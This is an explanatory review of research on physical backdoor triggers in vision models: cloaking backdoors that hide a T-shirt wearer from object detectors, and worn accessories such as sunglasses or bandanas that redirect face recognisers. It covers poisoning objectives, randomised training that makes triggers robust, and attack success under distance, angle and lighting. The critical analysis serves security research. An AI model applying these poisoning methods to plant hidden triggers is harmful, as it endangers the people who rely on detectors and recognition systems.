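# How well physical backdoor triggers survive movement, distance, angle, deformation and lighting

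## Backdoors, triggers and attack success rates on video

A backdoor is a behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present; otherwise, the model behaves normally. In computer vision, the trigger can be a pattern edited into an image file or a physical trigger, which is a real object or pattern in front of the camera, such as sunglasses, a sticker on a road sign or a T-shirt. An edited pattern can look the same every time, but a T-shirt's appearance changes as the cloth folds and its wearer walks, turns and passes from shade into sun. The camera therefore records a slightly different trigger in each frame, and the backdoor may activate on some frames and fail on others.

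Much of the work on this problem concerns object detectors, which find people, vehicles and signs in a picture and draw a box around each. With a cloaking backdoor, the detector draws no box around the person or object carrying the trigger. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving system that overlooks everyone in a particular company's uniform.

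### How a model learns a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, introduced the idea of a backdoor with a digit classifier and a road-sign classifier. They were worried about outsourcing, because training a large network is expensive and many users pay someone else to do it or download a finished model. Whoever trains the model can add behaviour the user never asked for, and someone who supplies only part of the training data can sometimes do the same.

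Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs lie from the labels in the training data. An attacker adds poisoned images, which are training images altered or wrongly labelled to teach the backdoor. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the resulting objective for a detector as a sum of two parts, which in simplified notation is

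$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(f_\theta(x'),\, y')$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an ordinary image with its correct label $y$, $x'$ is an image containing the trigger, and $y'$ is the label the attacker wants. Ordinary training treats the two sums alike. The trigger is the one feature that the poisoned images share and the clean ones lack, so the model can make both sums small by behaving normally on clean images and outputting $y'$ when the trigger is present.

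For an image classifier, the label $y'$ is usually a wrong class name. Researchers call this dirty-label poisoning. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the images and leaves the labels correct. Cloaking a person from a detector requires leaving that person unlabeled. Ma and colleagues photographed groups of people and drew boxes around everyone except the person in the trigger shirt, so that training treated the wearer as background.

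The poisoning rate is the poisoned share of the training data, about 3% in that experiment. Rates from different papers are hard to compare. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) point out in *BadDet+* that the rate is based on the number of images containing one poisoned object for some attacks, and on the number of poisoned objects for others. These counts can differ because one photograph of a street may contain twenty objects.

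A user who receives a model will normally check its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on data without the trigger. Such data cannot activate the backdoor, so the check measures only the first sum in the objective, which the attacker also has an incentive to keep low. Ma and colleagues trained clean and backdoored versions of YOLOv3, a widely used detector, and measured 86.19 for the clean version and 86.14 for the backdoored one on the standard 100-point accuracy scale for detectors. With the later YOLOv4, the backdoored version scored higher, 86.29 against 85.15, which they attributed to extra training on clean images.

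Face recognition shows the same pattern. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), backdoored networks reached 98.34% clean accuracy, compared with 97.86% for a benign network, and the backdoor worked on 99.19% of images with a superimposed trigger. Someone choosing between models by clean accuracy could therefore prefer the backdoored one. Other networks in the paper required two triggers at once. Their backdoor worked on 99.95% of images with both triggers and on 1.2% with either one missing, so a test set that happened to include only one of the two trigger accessories would have given almost no warning.

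### Physical triggers, digital triggers and adversarial patches

*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) lists several kinds of digital trigger: visible patches, patterns blended faintly into the whole image, semantic triggers, changes to an image's frequency content, and triggers computed separately for each input. Several of these are designed to go unnoticed by people, which is possible because the attacker sets the pixel values directly and the model receives exactly those values.

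Before a physical trigger reaches the model, light reflects off the object and passes through a lens onto a sensor, and software shrinks the frame to the model's input size. Liu and colleagues argue that changes in illumination, the limits of printing and partial occlusion weaken a faint, blended pattern until it fails, so a physical trigger has to be plainly visible. It can still avoid suspicion if it is an everyday object, such as a shop-bought T-shirt or the mug that Liu and colleagues photographed from several sides. This kind of physical trigger is called a natural trigger.

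An adversarial patch can look like a backdoor trigger, since it too may be a printed shirt that hides its wearer from a detector. But a patch is optimised to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Its designer needs no access to training, but the optimisation dictates the pattern, which is often garish and depends on the model under attack. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any object as the trigger, but must be able to alter the training data or the model.

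Ma and colleagues also claim that backdoors hold up better than patches in the physical world, citing earlier experiments in which movement, angle, distance and deformation badly weakened the patches' effect. The claim is plausible, but a comparison across studies with different garments, cameras and detectors cannot settle it. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* how patch designers can counter this weakening by optimising the pattern over many simulated angles and lighting conditions, much as a backdoor attacker can vary the poisoned images.

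### What an object detector outputs

A classifier gives one label for a whole picture, while a detector returns a list of detections, each with a bounding box (the position, width and height of a rectangle), a class such as "person" or "bicycle", and a confidence between 0 and 1.

YOLO detectors extract visual features, divide the picture into a grid, and propose candidate boxes for each grid cell. In the YOLOv5 detectors that Qian and colleagues examined, over 99% of the candidate "person" boxes had a confidence of 0.1 or less. Non-maximum suppression then removes duplicates by keeping only the highest-confidence box where several overlap heavily. The user sees only the remaining boxes above some confidence threshold. A backdoor therefore only needs to lower the confidence of the few strong boxes around a person to hide them.

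To decide whether a predicted box is correct, researchers compare it with a ground-truth box drawn by a human annotator. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes, and a prediction usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. For example, if a standing person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 300 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 75 × 300 = 22,500 square pixels and the combined area is 37,500. The IoU is 0.6, so the prediction is correct. If the error is 40 pixels, the overlap falls to 18,000, the combined area grows to 42,000, and the IoU drops to 0.43. The prediction then counts as a miss, although a person watching the screen would say the detector had found its target.

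Clean accuracy for detectors usually means mean average precision (mAP). Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some box matches. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more objects but also lets in more false boxes, so each class has a curve of precision against recall. The area under that curve is the average precision for the class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. mAP@0.5 means that a box needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as a match.

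mAP is a poor measure of disappearance, because duplicate boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong class names all lower it while the object stays detected. Some researchers also use it to measure the attack, reasoning that a detector that no longer finds triggered objects will score near zero. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) accepts a backdoored model into its test pool if mAP exceeds 0.6 on benign images and drops below 0.05 on triggered ones. Dunnett and colleagues re-tested an earlier disappearance attack on three detectors. On Faster R-CNN, triggered images gave an mAP of 3.75 out of 100, but only 44% of the objects had vanished. On FCOS the mAP was 4.89 and only 29% had vanished, while on DINO the mAP was 0.19 and 98% had vanished. They found frequent duplicates and "phantom" boxes near the targets, which lower mAP without hiding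 the objects.

Detectors also differ in how many passes they make. One-stage detectors, such as YOLO and CenterNet, predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify and refine them, which takes more computation. Newer transformer-based detectors, beginning with DETR, predict all the boxes together and don't need non-maximum suppression. The difference matters for backdoors because a two-stage detector trains its proposal step on a random sample of background regions, which may not include an unboxed person in a trigger shirt.

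### Attack success rate, frame by frame

The attack success rate (ASR) is, in the definition that *SoK* (2025) gives, the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) extends this to detectors by counting whatever misbehaviour the attacker wanted, including a missed detection. On video the inputs are frames. For cloaking, ASR is the share of frames in which no predicted box overlaps the trigger wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5:

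$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{frames with no matching box}}{\text{all tested frames}}$$

A hypothetical 10-second clip at 60 frames per second has 600 frames. If the backdoored detector draws a matching box around the wearer in 30 of them, it misses the wearer in 570, and the ASR is 570/600, or 95%. The ASR is the same whether those 30 frames are scattered or consecutive, though in the second case the system detects the wearer for an unbroken half-second.

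Raising the IoU threshold makes boxes harder to match, so more frames count as misses and a cloaking attack appears more successful. Backdoors that change an object's label appear less successful, because the attacker needs a matching box with the wrong class. For these label-changing attacks, Dunnett and colleagues found that ASR was stable up to a threshold of 0.8.

Detectors also miss people when there is no backdoor. The clean miss rate is the share of the same frames in which an unpoisoned detector misses the target. If an unpoisoned model lost the wearer in 12 of the 600 frames above, its clean miss rate would be 2%, and not all of the 95% could be attributed to the backdoor. In the nine videos of Qian and colleagues, an unpoisoned YOLOv5 missed the wearer in 0.6% to 5.0% of frames. Misses at these rates could explain much of an ASR of 7%, but little of an ASR of 95%.

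The attack success rate also depends on which frames are counted in the denominator. When the wearer's back hides a chest print, the frame has no visible trigger, so a detection is correct. Ma and colleagues therefore marked a clip of people walking away from the camera as not applicable.

### What the camera delivers to the model

Distance has the simplest geometry. The width of an object in the image, in pixels, is

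$$w = \frac{f \times W}{d}$$

where $W$ is the object's real width, $d$ its distance from the camera and $f$ the focal length expressed in pixels. For a frame 1920 pixels wide and an assumed horizontal field of view of 70 degrees, $f$ is 960 divided by the tangent of 35 degrees, or about 1,371 pixels. A shirt print 0.3 m wide therefore spans about 206 pixels at 2 m. The detector never receives those 206 pixels. The YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 models in the T-shirt experiments take inputs 416 pixels wide, so software first shrinks the frame to a little over a fifth of its width.

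| Distance | Print width in the full frame | At 416 pixels (YOLOv3, YOLOv4) | At 512 pixels (CenterNet) | At 640 pixels (YOLOv5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 206 | 45 | 55 | 69 |
| 5 m | 82 | 18 | 22 | 27 |
| 10 m | 41 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

At 10 m, a cartoon on a shirt is a blur nine pixels across and covers one twenty-fifth of the image area it covered at 2 m. A lens with a narrower field of view would help because the shirt would fill more of the frame. A higher-resolution camera would help only if the detector also accepted a larger input.

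Liu and colleagues trained a DETR detector on 640-pixel images with a pasted trigger 50 pixels wide, then resized the trigger at test time. ASR was 87% at 50 pixels and below 10% at 10 pixels. For the shirt print and camera above, those widths correspond to standing 2.7 m and 13.7 m away. The researchers attribute much of the weakness of small triggers to downsampling, in which the network repeatedly condenses the image as it extracts features and loses very small patterns. ASR also fell, to about 70%, when the trigger was enlarged to 100 pixels, so a backdoor trained at one size can weaken as its trigger approaches the camera.

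Trigger sizes in the training images therefore matter as well as the pixel count. Dunnett and colleagues tested an attack on Faster R-CNN that was trained with a fixed-size trigger, and ASR dropped from 61.8% to 38.2% when the trigger scaled with the object carrying it. After training with triggers of random sizes, ASR was 61.6% with the fixed-size trigger and 61.9% with the scaled one.

When the wearer turns away from the camera, the print's apparent width is multiplied by the cosine of the angle. A turn of 30 degrees reduces the width by 13%, a turn of 60 degrees halves it, and at 80 degrees about a sixth remains. The height does not change, so the print is squeezed as well as smaller, and the edges inside it tilt. At 5 m and 60 degrees, the 0.3 m print is about 9 pixels wide in the input to a 416-pixel detector and, if the print is square and the resizing keeps its proportions, 18 pixels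 tall. Past 90 degrees, a print on a flat chest is out of sight. A camera mounted high on a wall squeezes the print vertically in the same way.

Both of these effects change the print as they would a flat board, but cloth also folds. When the wearer sits, reaches or twists, folds hide some strips of the print, bring distant parts of it together, and give each visible strip a different angle and shading. No single resizing or rotation reproduces this non-rigid deformation. A trigger that depends on one small detail can lose that detail in a crease, whereas a large area of plain colour loses little.

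Motion blur occurs because the image moves across the sensor while the shutter is open. At 60 frames per second, the exposure can last at most a sixtieth of a second. Someone crossing the view at 1.5 m per second moves 2.5 cm in that time, a twelfth of the width of a 0.3 m print. This proportion is the same at any distance because the print and the smear shrink together. Panning the camera at 30 degrees per second for the same exposure smears everything near the centre of the picture by about 12 pixels in the full frame, which is 6% of the print's width at 2 m but 29% at 10 m. Movement also changes distance and angle from one frame to the next, so listing it as a separate factor partly counts those two again.

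Dim light reduces the contrast between a print's colours. Digital images commonly store brightness from 0 to 255. Suppose, ignoring the corrections that cameras apply, that two colours in a print register as 100 and 200 under good light. With a quarter of the light they register as 25 and 50, and random sensor noise that was trivial against a difference of 100 matters more against a difference of 25. The camera can compensate for this underexposure by amplifying the signal, which also amplifies the noise, or by holding the shutter open longer, which adds blur. Backlight causes underexposure even in a bright scene, because the camera sets its exposure for the window or sky behind the wearer and the wearer's front goes dark.

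Overexposure destroys the trigger's pattern. If its two colours register as 100 and 200, three times the light would raise them to 300 and 600. The sensor cuts both off at 255, so the pattern becomes a uniform white patch that no later processing can restore. Qian and colleagues attribute their backdoor's weaker results in very bright scenes to this kind of damage.

### Pasted images, rendered scenes and recorded video

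Researchers test triggers against these changes in three ways. The easiest is to use software to paste the trigger into existing photographs, which lets them test it on thousands of images. Qian and colleagues used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and added noise, blur and rain. But this method only includes effects that someone has programmed. Qian and colleagues simulated changes in light by scaling each image's colour saturation, which is a rough substitute for a dark room or an overexposed sky. They also note that the person in a flat photograph cannot be rotated.

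Results from pasted triggers can also fail to carry over to real ones. Dunnett and colleagues trained detectors on traffic signs with a pasted blue square. Their own disappearance attack on the one-stage detector FCOS succeeded on 93.8% of signs when the square was pasted into the test images and on 59.6% when the signs were photographed with a real square.

Experimenters can rotate objects in rendered 3D scenes. Qian and colleagues dressed a computer model of a person in a printed T-shirt and placed it in virtual scenes that included a studio, a corridor, a factory and a trail. They varied distance (2 to 12 m), rotation (up to 60 degrees), lamp intensity and raindrop density. This is the best design for isolating a cause, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant. It is only as realistic as its models of the cloth, the light and the lens.

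Recorded video contains all the real effects at once, including ones that nobody thought to model. A person walking up a ramp towards a camera comes closer, turns and steps from shadow into daylight within a few seconds. A high ASR over the clip means that the trigger survived the combination, but if the ASR is low, it is unclear which change was responsible. Filming and labelling are slow, and most studies have few clips. Ma and colleagues had nineteen, and Qian and colleagues had nine. The frame counts are much larger, about 11,800 in Ma's study, but neighbouring frames a sixtieth of a second apart are nearly identical.

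## Worn accessories as triggers in face recognition

Before anyone filmed such clips, researchers tested physical triggers on still photographs, mostly of faces. The simplest experiment of this period used no accessory. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Their trigger was a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner. They called a trigger static if it had the same pattern and position in training and testing, as in most earlier attacks. They then moved or recoloured the square in the test images only.

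Shifting the trigger by two or three pixels cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. That distance is less than a tenth of the image's width but most of the trigger's, so the pattern landed on pixels where it had hardly ever appeared in training. The success rate also dropped sharply when the trigger's grey pixels became darker, but barely changed when they became brighter. Li and colleagues don't explain this difference, but a likely reason is that darkening the grey pixels removes their contrast with the black ones, while brightening increases it.

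They then randomised the training. Each time a poisoned image came up, software flipped it left to right at random, shrank it by up to four pixels and padded it back to full size with a random border. In the training objective given earlier, the second sum becomes

$$\sum_{\text{poisoned}} \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\,L(f_\theta(t(x')),\, y')\,\big]$$

where $t$ is a randomly drawn transformation and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over all the draws. Computing that average exactly would take too long, so each image gets one draw per pass through the data.

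This works because the model can learn a static trigger in several ways. The exact position, the exact shade and the arrangement of the pixels all predict the attacker's label perfectly, and training does nothing to favour the one that still works when the trigger is photographed. Once the trigger moves around, no single position appears in every poisoned image, and the loss stays low only if the model gives one label to the whole range of appearances. The same reasoning implies that the robustness extends about as far as the range of variation in training, which did not include brightness.

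With the static trigger, shrinking and padding the test images by four pixels reduced ASR to about 1.5% on both classifiers. Randomised training raised it to 100%. A clean-label attack with fewer poisoned images improved nearly as much, from 3.7% to 90.9% on one classifier, but its ASR on unaltered images fell from 95.6% to 86.0%. These tests favoured the attack because the test images underwent the same flips and shrinks as the training images. Li and colleagues also printed some of the pictures and photographed them from near and far. The randomised backdoor worked on all of them and the static one failed, but they don't say how many there were, so the result is only illustrative.

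Triggers withstood distortion better on larger images. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, distorted the square trigger of a ready-made backdoored face recogniser covering 2,622 people. The undistorted square had an ASR of 89%. Rotating or covering it lowered ASR steadily, and shrinking it lowered ASR more than enlarging it did. Shifting it had an uneven effect, and ASR rose when the square moved towards the centre of the image. Changes too slight to see never brought ASR below 50%. Eight volunteers then held a printed square beside their faces in front of a webcam, in mixed lighting. ASR was close to that of a digital square with the same shift, rotation or size, but the classifier's confidence was generally lower, so a system that rejects uncertain matches would have stopped some of these attempts.

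### Seven accessories and ten volunteers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, tested triggers that people wear. They photographed five friends from five angles, once in sunglasses and once in reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. To test one friend, they trained the model on the other four friends' photographs and on digitally edited faces, so the training data did not include the tested friend's face. With sunglasses, the attack success rate reached 100% for two friends with 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200. Reading glasses worked less well. Some pictures from extreme angles, showing little more than the side of the frame, still activated the backdoor. Each person's success rate is based on only five pictures per type of glasses, so one picture changes it by 20 percentage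 points.

*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) provided the first large dataset. It contains 3,205 phone photographs of ten volunteers, taken indoors and outdoors, with and without seven off-the-shelf accessories. The researchers retrained the last layers of three existing face recognisers to identify the volunteers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training images were poisoned, meaning that they showed a volunteer wearing the trigger but were labelled as someone else. The table gives ASR followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over ten choices of target person.

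| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 98 / 90 | 96 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 92 |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99 / 99 | 99 / 90 | 95 / 93 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 95 / 97 | 81 / 94 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 94 |
| Clip-on earrings | 69 / 92 | 58 / 89 | 85 / 63 |

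Every accessory reached at least 94%, except the earrings and the tape on DenseNet. Those figures are high for real objects, but the test was easier than it looks because the poisoned training images and the test images came from a random split of the same photographs, so each volunteer appeared in both sets. To compensate for a small dataset, Wenger and colleagues also randomly flipped the training images, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height. The same kind of randomisation restored the effectiveness of the CIFAR-10 trigger, and they report no results without it.

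A 25% poisoning rate is also hard for an attacker to achieve. In a harder test, Wenger and colleagues mixed their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' share of the data. Attack success stayed at 97% or above for the sunglasses, bandana and tattoos, but fell to 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape.

The paper does not report how lighting affects the triggers. It pools the indoor and outdoor photographs, and Wenger and colleagues describe the faces as mostly straight-on and well lit. They tested the effect of image quality by adding blur, compression and random noise only to the test images. Sunglasses and the bandana, the two biggest objects, kept a high attack success rate even when the damage made the model misidentify faces without triggers. For some of the smaller triggers, attack success rate and clean accuracy declined roughly together.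 A camera poor enough to disable those triggers would therefore also make ordinary face recognition less accurate.

The researchers also ran a small video test, filming volunteers in the bandana with a different phone in a new setting. They used software to cut the faces out of the footage and measured an ASR of 95%. This is better evidence than the main table because neither the footage nor its backgrounds were used in training. But the paper doesn't report how many people or frames the test covered, and the result would have left out any frame in which the software found no face.

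### Earrings and the edge of the face

Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' failure to their location rather than their small size, because tattoos of about the same size worked well. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the classifier's output showed that it relied on the middle of the face, even in models trained with the earring backdoor. When they digitally moved the earring to the centre of the face and retrained VGG16, the attack success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses down to the neck lowered their rate from 99% to 81%, and the bandana's rate fell from 98% to 72%.

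The DenseNet results fit this account less well. Sunglasses had an ASR of 100% on the neck, compared with 95% on the face, but clean accuracy fell from 98% to 82%. Wenger and colleagues found that models with off-face triggers tend to misidentify ordinary faces as the target person, probably because training associated the target with facial features that happened to appear in the poisoned photographs. The ASR counts these errors as successful attacks even when the trigger didn't cause them. The 85% ASR for earrings on DenseNet may also be inflated, since clean accuracy was only 63%.

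Pasquini and Böhme found a similar effect, though their square worked better in pictures where it did not touch the face, which seems to contradict the earring result. The faces in those pictures were small, and even the unpoisoned recogniser performed poorly on them. Poisoning had turned many of its errors into predictions of the target.

The evidence supports the narrow claim that a trigger at the edge of the face is hard to teach cleanly to a model that already relies mainly on the centre. Trigger size probably still matters somewhat, because the tape and dots became less effective when there were fewer poisoned images.

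A model that recognizes a trigger despite variation may also respond to other objects. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, and more than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. Hats and headbands were among those that activated it most often. The sunglasses backdoor was more selective, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. It was more selective because three volunteers wore ordinary eyeglasses in the clean data. After the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time. Without clean examples of similar objects, the model does not learn to distinguish them from the trigger.

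### Simulated distance, angle, light and noise

Xue, He and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World*, objected that Wenger's volunteers faced the camera at a convenient distance and wore the trigger the same way as in the training pictures. In each round of training, their own method, PTB (physical transformations for backdoors), has a 50% chance of altering each poisoned image. When it does, it resizes the image to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its original size, tilts it sideways or vertically by up to 90 degrees, rotates it in the plane of the picture, changes its brightness and adds noise.

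The researchers trained a face recogniser on 10,000 images of 100 people, including 50 poisoned images (0.5%). The triggers were real objects worn on the attacker's face: a black square 6 cm wide, a black triangle and a pair of black-framed glasses. The researchers photographed the attacker in a "Simple" scene with ideal conditions and a "Complex" scene with difficult ones. The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

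| Trigger | Simple, without PTB | Simple, with PTB | Complex, without PTB | Complex, with PTB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on forehead | 91 | 99 | 5 | 78 |
| Triangle on forehead | 96 | 97 | 11 | 82 |
| Black-framed glasses | 96 | 100 | 9 | 79 |
| Square on chin | 87 | 97 | 10 | 75 |

The transformations hardly mattered under good conditions, but in the Complex scene they raised the ASR from near zero to about 80%. In a separate run with one target person, 50 poisoned images gave an ASR of 15% in the Complex scene without PTB and 90% with it. Without PTB, the ASR remained low even with 100 poisoned images. This agrees with the explanation above, since extra copies of a narrow range of views do not widen the range. The journal version, *PTB*, repeats the comparison on a second set of faces and reports ASRs of 78% to 86% with the transformations and 13% to 21% without them.

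The gap is too large to be sampling error, but the exact percentages are imprecise. Each setting had 20 photographs, so one photograph changes a result by five percentage points. The 78% for the square is an average over five target people, whose results ranged from 65% to 90%. More seriously, Xue and colleagues never define "Complex" in metres, degrees or units of light, so a reader cannot tell whether the attacker stood 3 m or 10 m away, or which difficulty made the plain backdoor fail. They also applied the five kinds of change only together, so their effects cannot be ranked. The resizing range is modest too. For a face at 2 m, it corresponds to standing between about 1.7 m and 2.5 m from the camera.

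PTB transforms only the poisoned images, whereas Wenger and colleagues transformed clean and poisoned images alike. Almost all the tilted, darkened and noisy faces in PTB's training data are therefore labeled as the target, so the model could learn to associate poor image quality itself with the target. To test this, one could photograph the same person in the Complex scene without the trigger and count how often the model still identifies them as the target, but the 2021 paper reports no such count. The results in the Simple scene show that the trigger has some effect, but part of the improvement in the Complex scene could come from the distortion.

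Later researchers applied the idea to object detectors. Qian and colleagues varied the trigger's size and trained against simulated physical noise. *Detector Collapse* (2024) attributes the weakness of physical triggers at changing distances and angles to their fixed pattern. Instead of a fixed pattern, it uses many slightly different generated versions of an everyday object, such as a basketball, in training.

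### What a cropped face leaves untested

Face recognition removes much of the variation before the classifier receives the image. Software finds the face, crops it, often levels the eyes, and resizes the result to a standard width, which was 224 pixels in the experiments of both Wenger and Xue. With the camera from the earlier distance table, a face 15 cm wide spans about 103 pixels at 2 m and 21 pixels at 10 m, but the classifier receives both at the same size. The more distant face loses detail, but a square on the forehead still fills the same share of the picture. A detector takes in the whole scene, so the square fills less of its input as the person moves away.

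The range of angles is also limited, because a system that cannot find a face in a frame never passes that frame to the classifier. Neither Wenger nor Xue reports ASR at each angle, and Chen's side views are too few to show how ASR varies with angle.

The photographs show almost no deformation of the triggers. Sunglasses are rigid, and tape or a tattoo on the forehead moves only as much as the skin does. The bandana is cloth, but it is stretched over the head and has little room to fold. A loose T-shirt on someone who walks, sits and turns is much harder to recognise, and we can't predict from these photographs how well it would work as a trigger.

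Separate photographs also cannot show whether the failures would cluster in a video, for instance whenever the wearer turned towards a window. This hardly matters for a door lock that takes one picture, but it matters for a surveillance camera, which records the same person in many frames.

Later datasets addressed some of these limitations. For *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), researchers spent two months photographing ten volunteers in varied weather and at varied angles and distances, and collected about 21,000 images. About 8,100 of these show other objects, to measure how often they accidentally activate the backdoor, as happened with the bandana trigger. The images are still phone photos, 224 pixels wide, and the task is still to identify people by their faces.

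## A shop-bought T-shirt tested on nineteen videos

Ma and colleagues tested the kind of loose garment missing from the face photographs. They first circulated the study in 2022 and published it in August 2025 at ASIA CCS, a computer-security conference. *CIS-BA* (2025), a later paper on physical triggers, credits them with the first attack to use a T-shirt as the trigger against an object detector.

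The trigger is a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear on the chest, which Ma and colleagues bought online for about $3.50. They didn't design or optimise the print. The backdoor is meant to activate only when the shirt has both the colour and the bear, so the detector should still draw a box around a person in a plain blue shirt or in a black shirt with the same bear.

### Training photographs and test clips

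To make the poisoned images, the researchers filmed three volunteers indoors and outdoors, in the blue shirt and in black and yellow versions of it. They took 502 stills from this footage, put bounding boxes around everyone except the person in blue, and added the stills to 14,041 ordinary photographs from PASCAL VOC, a standard collection with 20 labelled kinds of object. They then added 50 more poisoned images taken in poor light and at long distances, which made the backdoor more reliable in several of the test clips.

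They trained three one-stage detectors, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and CenterNet, on this mixture. Unlike the YOLO models, CenterNet does not start from preset box shapes. For these three, the researchers changed only the data, not the training procedure, so the results show what an attacker could achieve by supplying images. The same images had little effect on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN.

The researchers filmed the test videos on an iPhone 11 at 1080p and 60 frames per second, each in one unedited shot. Seventeen were staged and last 190 seconds in total, or about 11,400 frames. They filmed the other two in a crowded underground cafeteria, where only the person in the trigger shirt knew about the experiment. These two add about 480 frames, bringing the total to the paper's figure of roughly 11,800.

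None of the people who wear the trigger shirt in the test clips appear in the training images, so the detectors could not have learned to ignore a particular person. This makes the test stricter than Wenger's face experiments, where each volunteer appeared in both sets. The training and test locations may overlap, however. *TransCAB* (2022), a related study by the same group with the same shirt, sorts its poisoned images into six scenarios and its test videos into six types of scene. If the poisoned images in the main study came from the same corridors and courtyards as the test clips, the results are weaker evidence of how the backdoor would work somewhere new.

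### Results by scene

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent for every clip except clip 14, in which people walk away from the camera. An angle of 0° means the person is facing the camera.

| Clip | Scene and light | Distance | Angle | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indoors, normal light | 1–2 m | 0° to 150° | 88.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Indoors, normal light | 1–2 m | full turn | 82.9 | 96.9 | 100 |
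| 3 | Indoors, normal light | 1 m | 0° | 100 | 87.4 | 100 |
| 4 | Corridor, partly backlit | 0–5 m | 0° | 98.1 | 100 | 91.4 |
| 5 | Indoors, moving camera | 0–1 m | −180° to 30° | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 6 | Outdoors, sunshine | 0–7 m | 0° to 45° | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 7, 10 | Outdoors, sunshine | 0–7 m | 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | Outdoors, sunshine | 0–7 m | −15° to 60° | 96.9 | 97.2 | 96.4 |
| 9 | Outdoors, sunshine | 0–7 m | −90° to 60° | 99.6 | 99.7 | 97.1 |
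| 11–13 | Car-park ramp, dark to bright | 0–8 m | 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | Basketball court, bright sun | 1–10 m | 0° | 100 | 98.3 | 100 |
| 16 | Basketball court, bright sun | 1–10 m | 0° | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
| 17 | Basketball court, bright sun | 1–10 m | 0° | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Crowd, two clips | Cafeteria, poor light | under 4 m | up to 10° | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three indoor clips averaged 90.5% for YOLOv3, 94.7% for YOLOv4 and 100% for CenterNet. The five outdoor clips averaged 99.3%, 99.4% and 98.4%. On the basketball court, with more than ten people in view, YOLOv3 and CenterNet never detected the wearer, and YOLOv4 averaged 99.1%. Each clip counts equally in these averages, whether it lasts six seconds or 22.

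High averages can hide brief failures that matter in practice. YOLOv3's 82.9% in clip 2 means it drew a box around the wearer for nearly a second in total, which could still set off an alarm that needs only a few detections. Excluding the cafeteria, the table has 48 combinations of clip and detector, and in 32 of them the wearer stayed hidden in every counted frame.

Ma and colleagues do not report a clean miss rate. They note that the backdoored detectors found the other people, along with bicycles, chairs and plants, but they illustrate this with sample frames and give no counts. Misses unrelated to the backdoor are most plausible in the dim cafeteria, where people and tables partly block the view.

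Accuracy on clean images would have given a user no reason to suspect the backdoor. On the 2,510 VOC test images, CenterNet scored 76.53 with the backdoor and 76.50 without it, and the two YOLO models showed similarly small or favourable changes. Accuracy on people, the class the poisoning targeted, changed by less than one point in all three detectors. Some unrelated classes changed more. YOLOv3 lost 3.3 points on aeroplanes, YOLOv4 gained 5.5 on cows, and CenterNet lost 4.7 on potted plants. Changes of this size in both directions look like ordinary variation between training runs.

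All of these figures come from one shirt design. The paper's abstract also lists hats as triggers, but the hat appeared only in a preliminary demonstration video, and the paper reports no success rate for it.

### Blue shirts without the bear

In clip 14, three people walk down the car-park ramp with their backs to the camera. One of them wears the trigger shirt, but the bear on its front is out of sight. The backdoored detector missed this person in 5 of 661 frames, or 0.75%. Ma and colleagues give a single figure for the clip and don't say which detector produced it.

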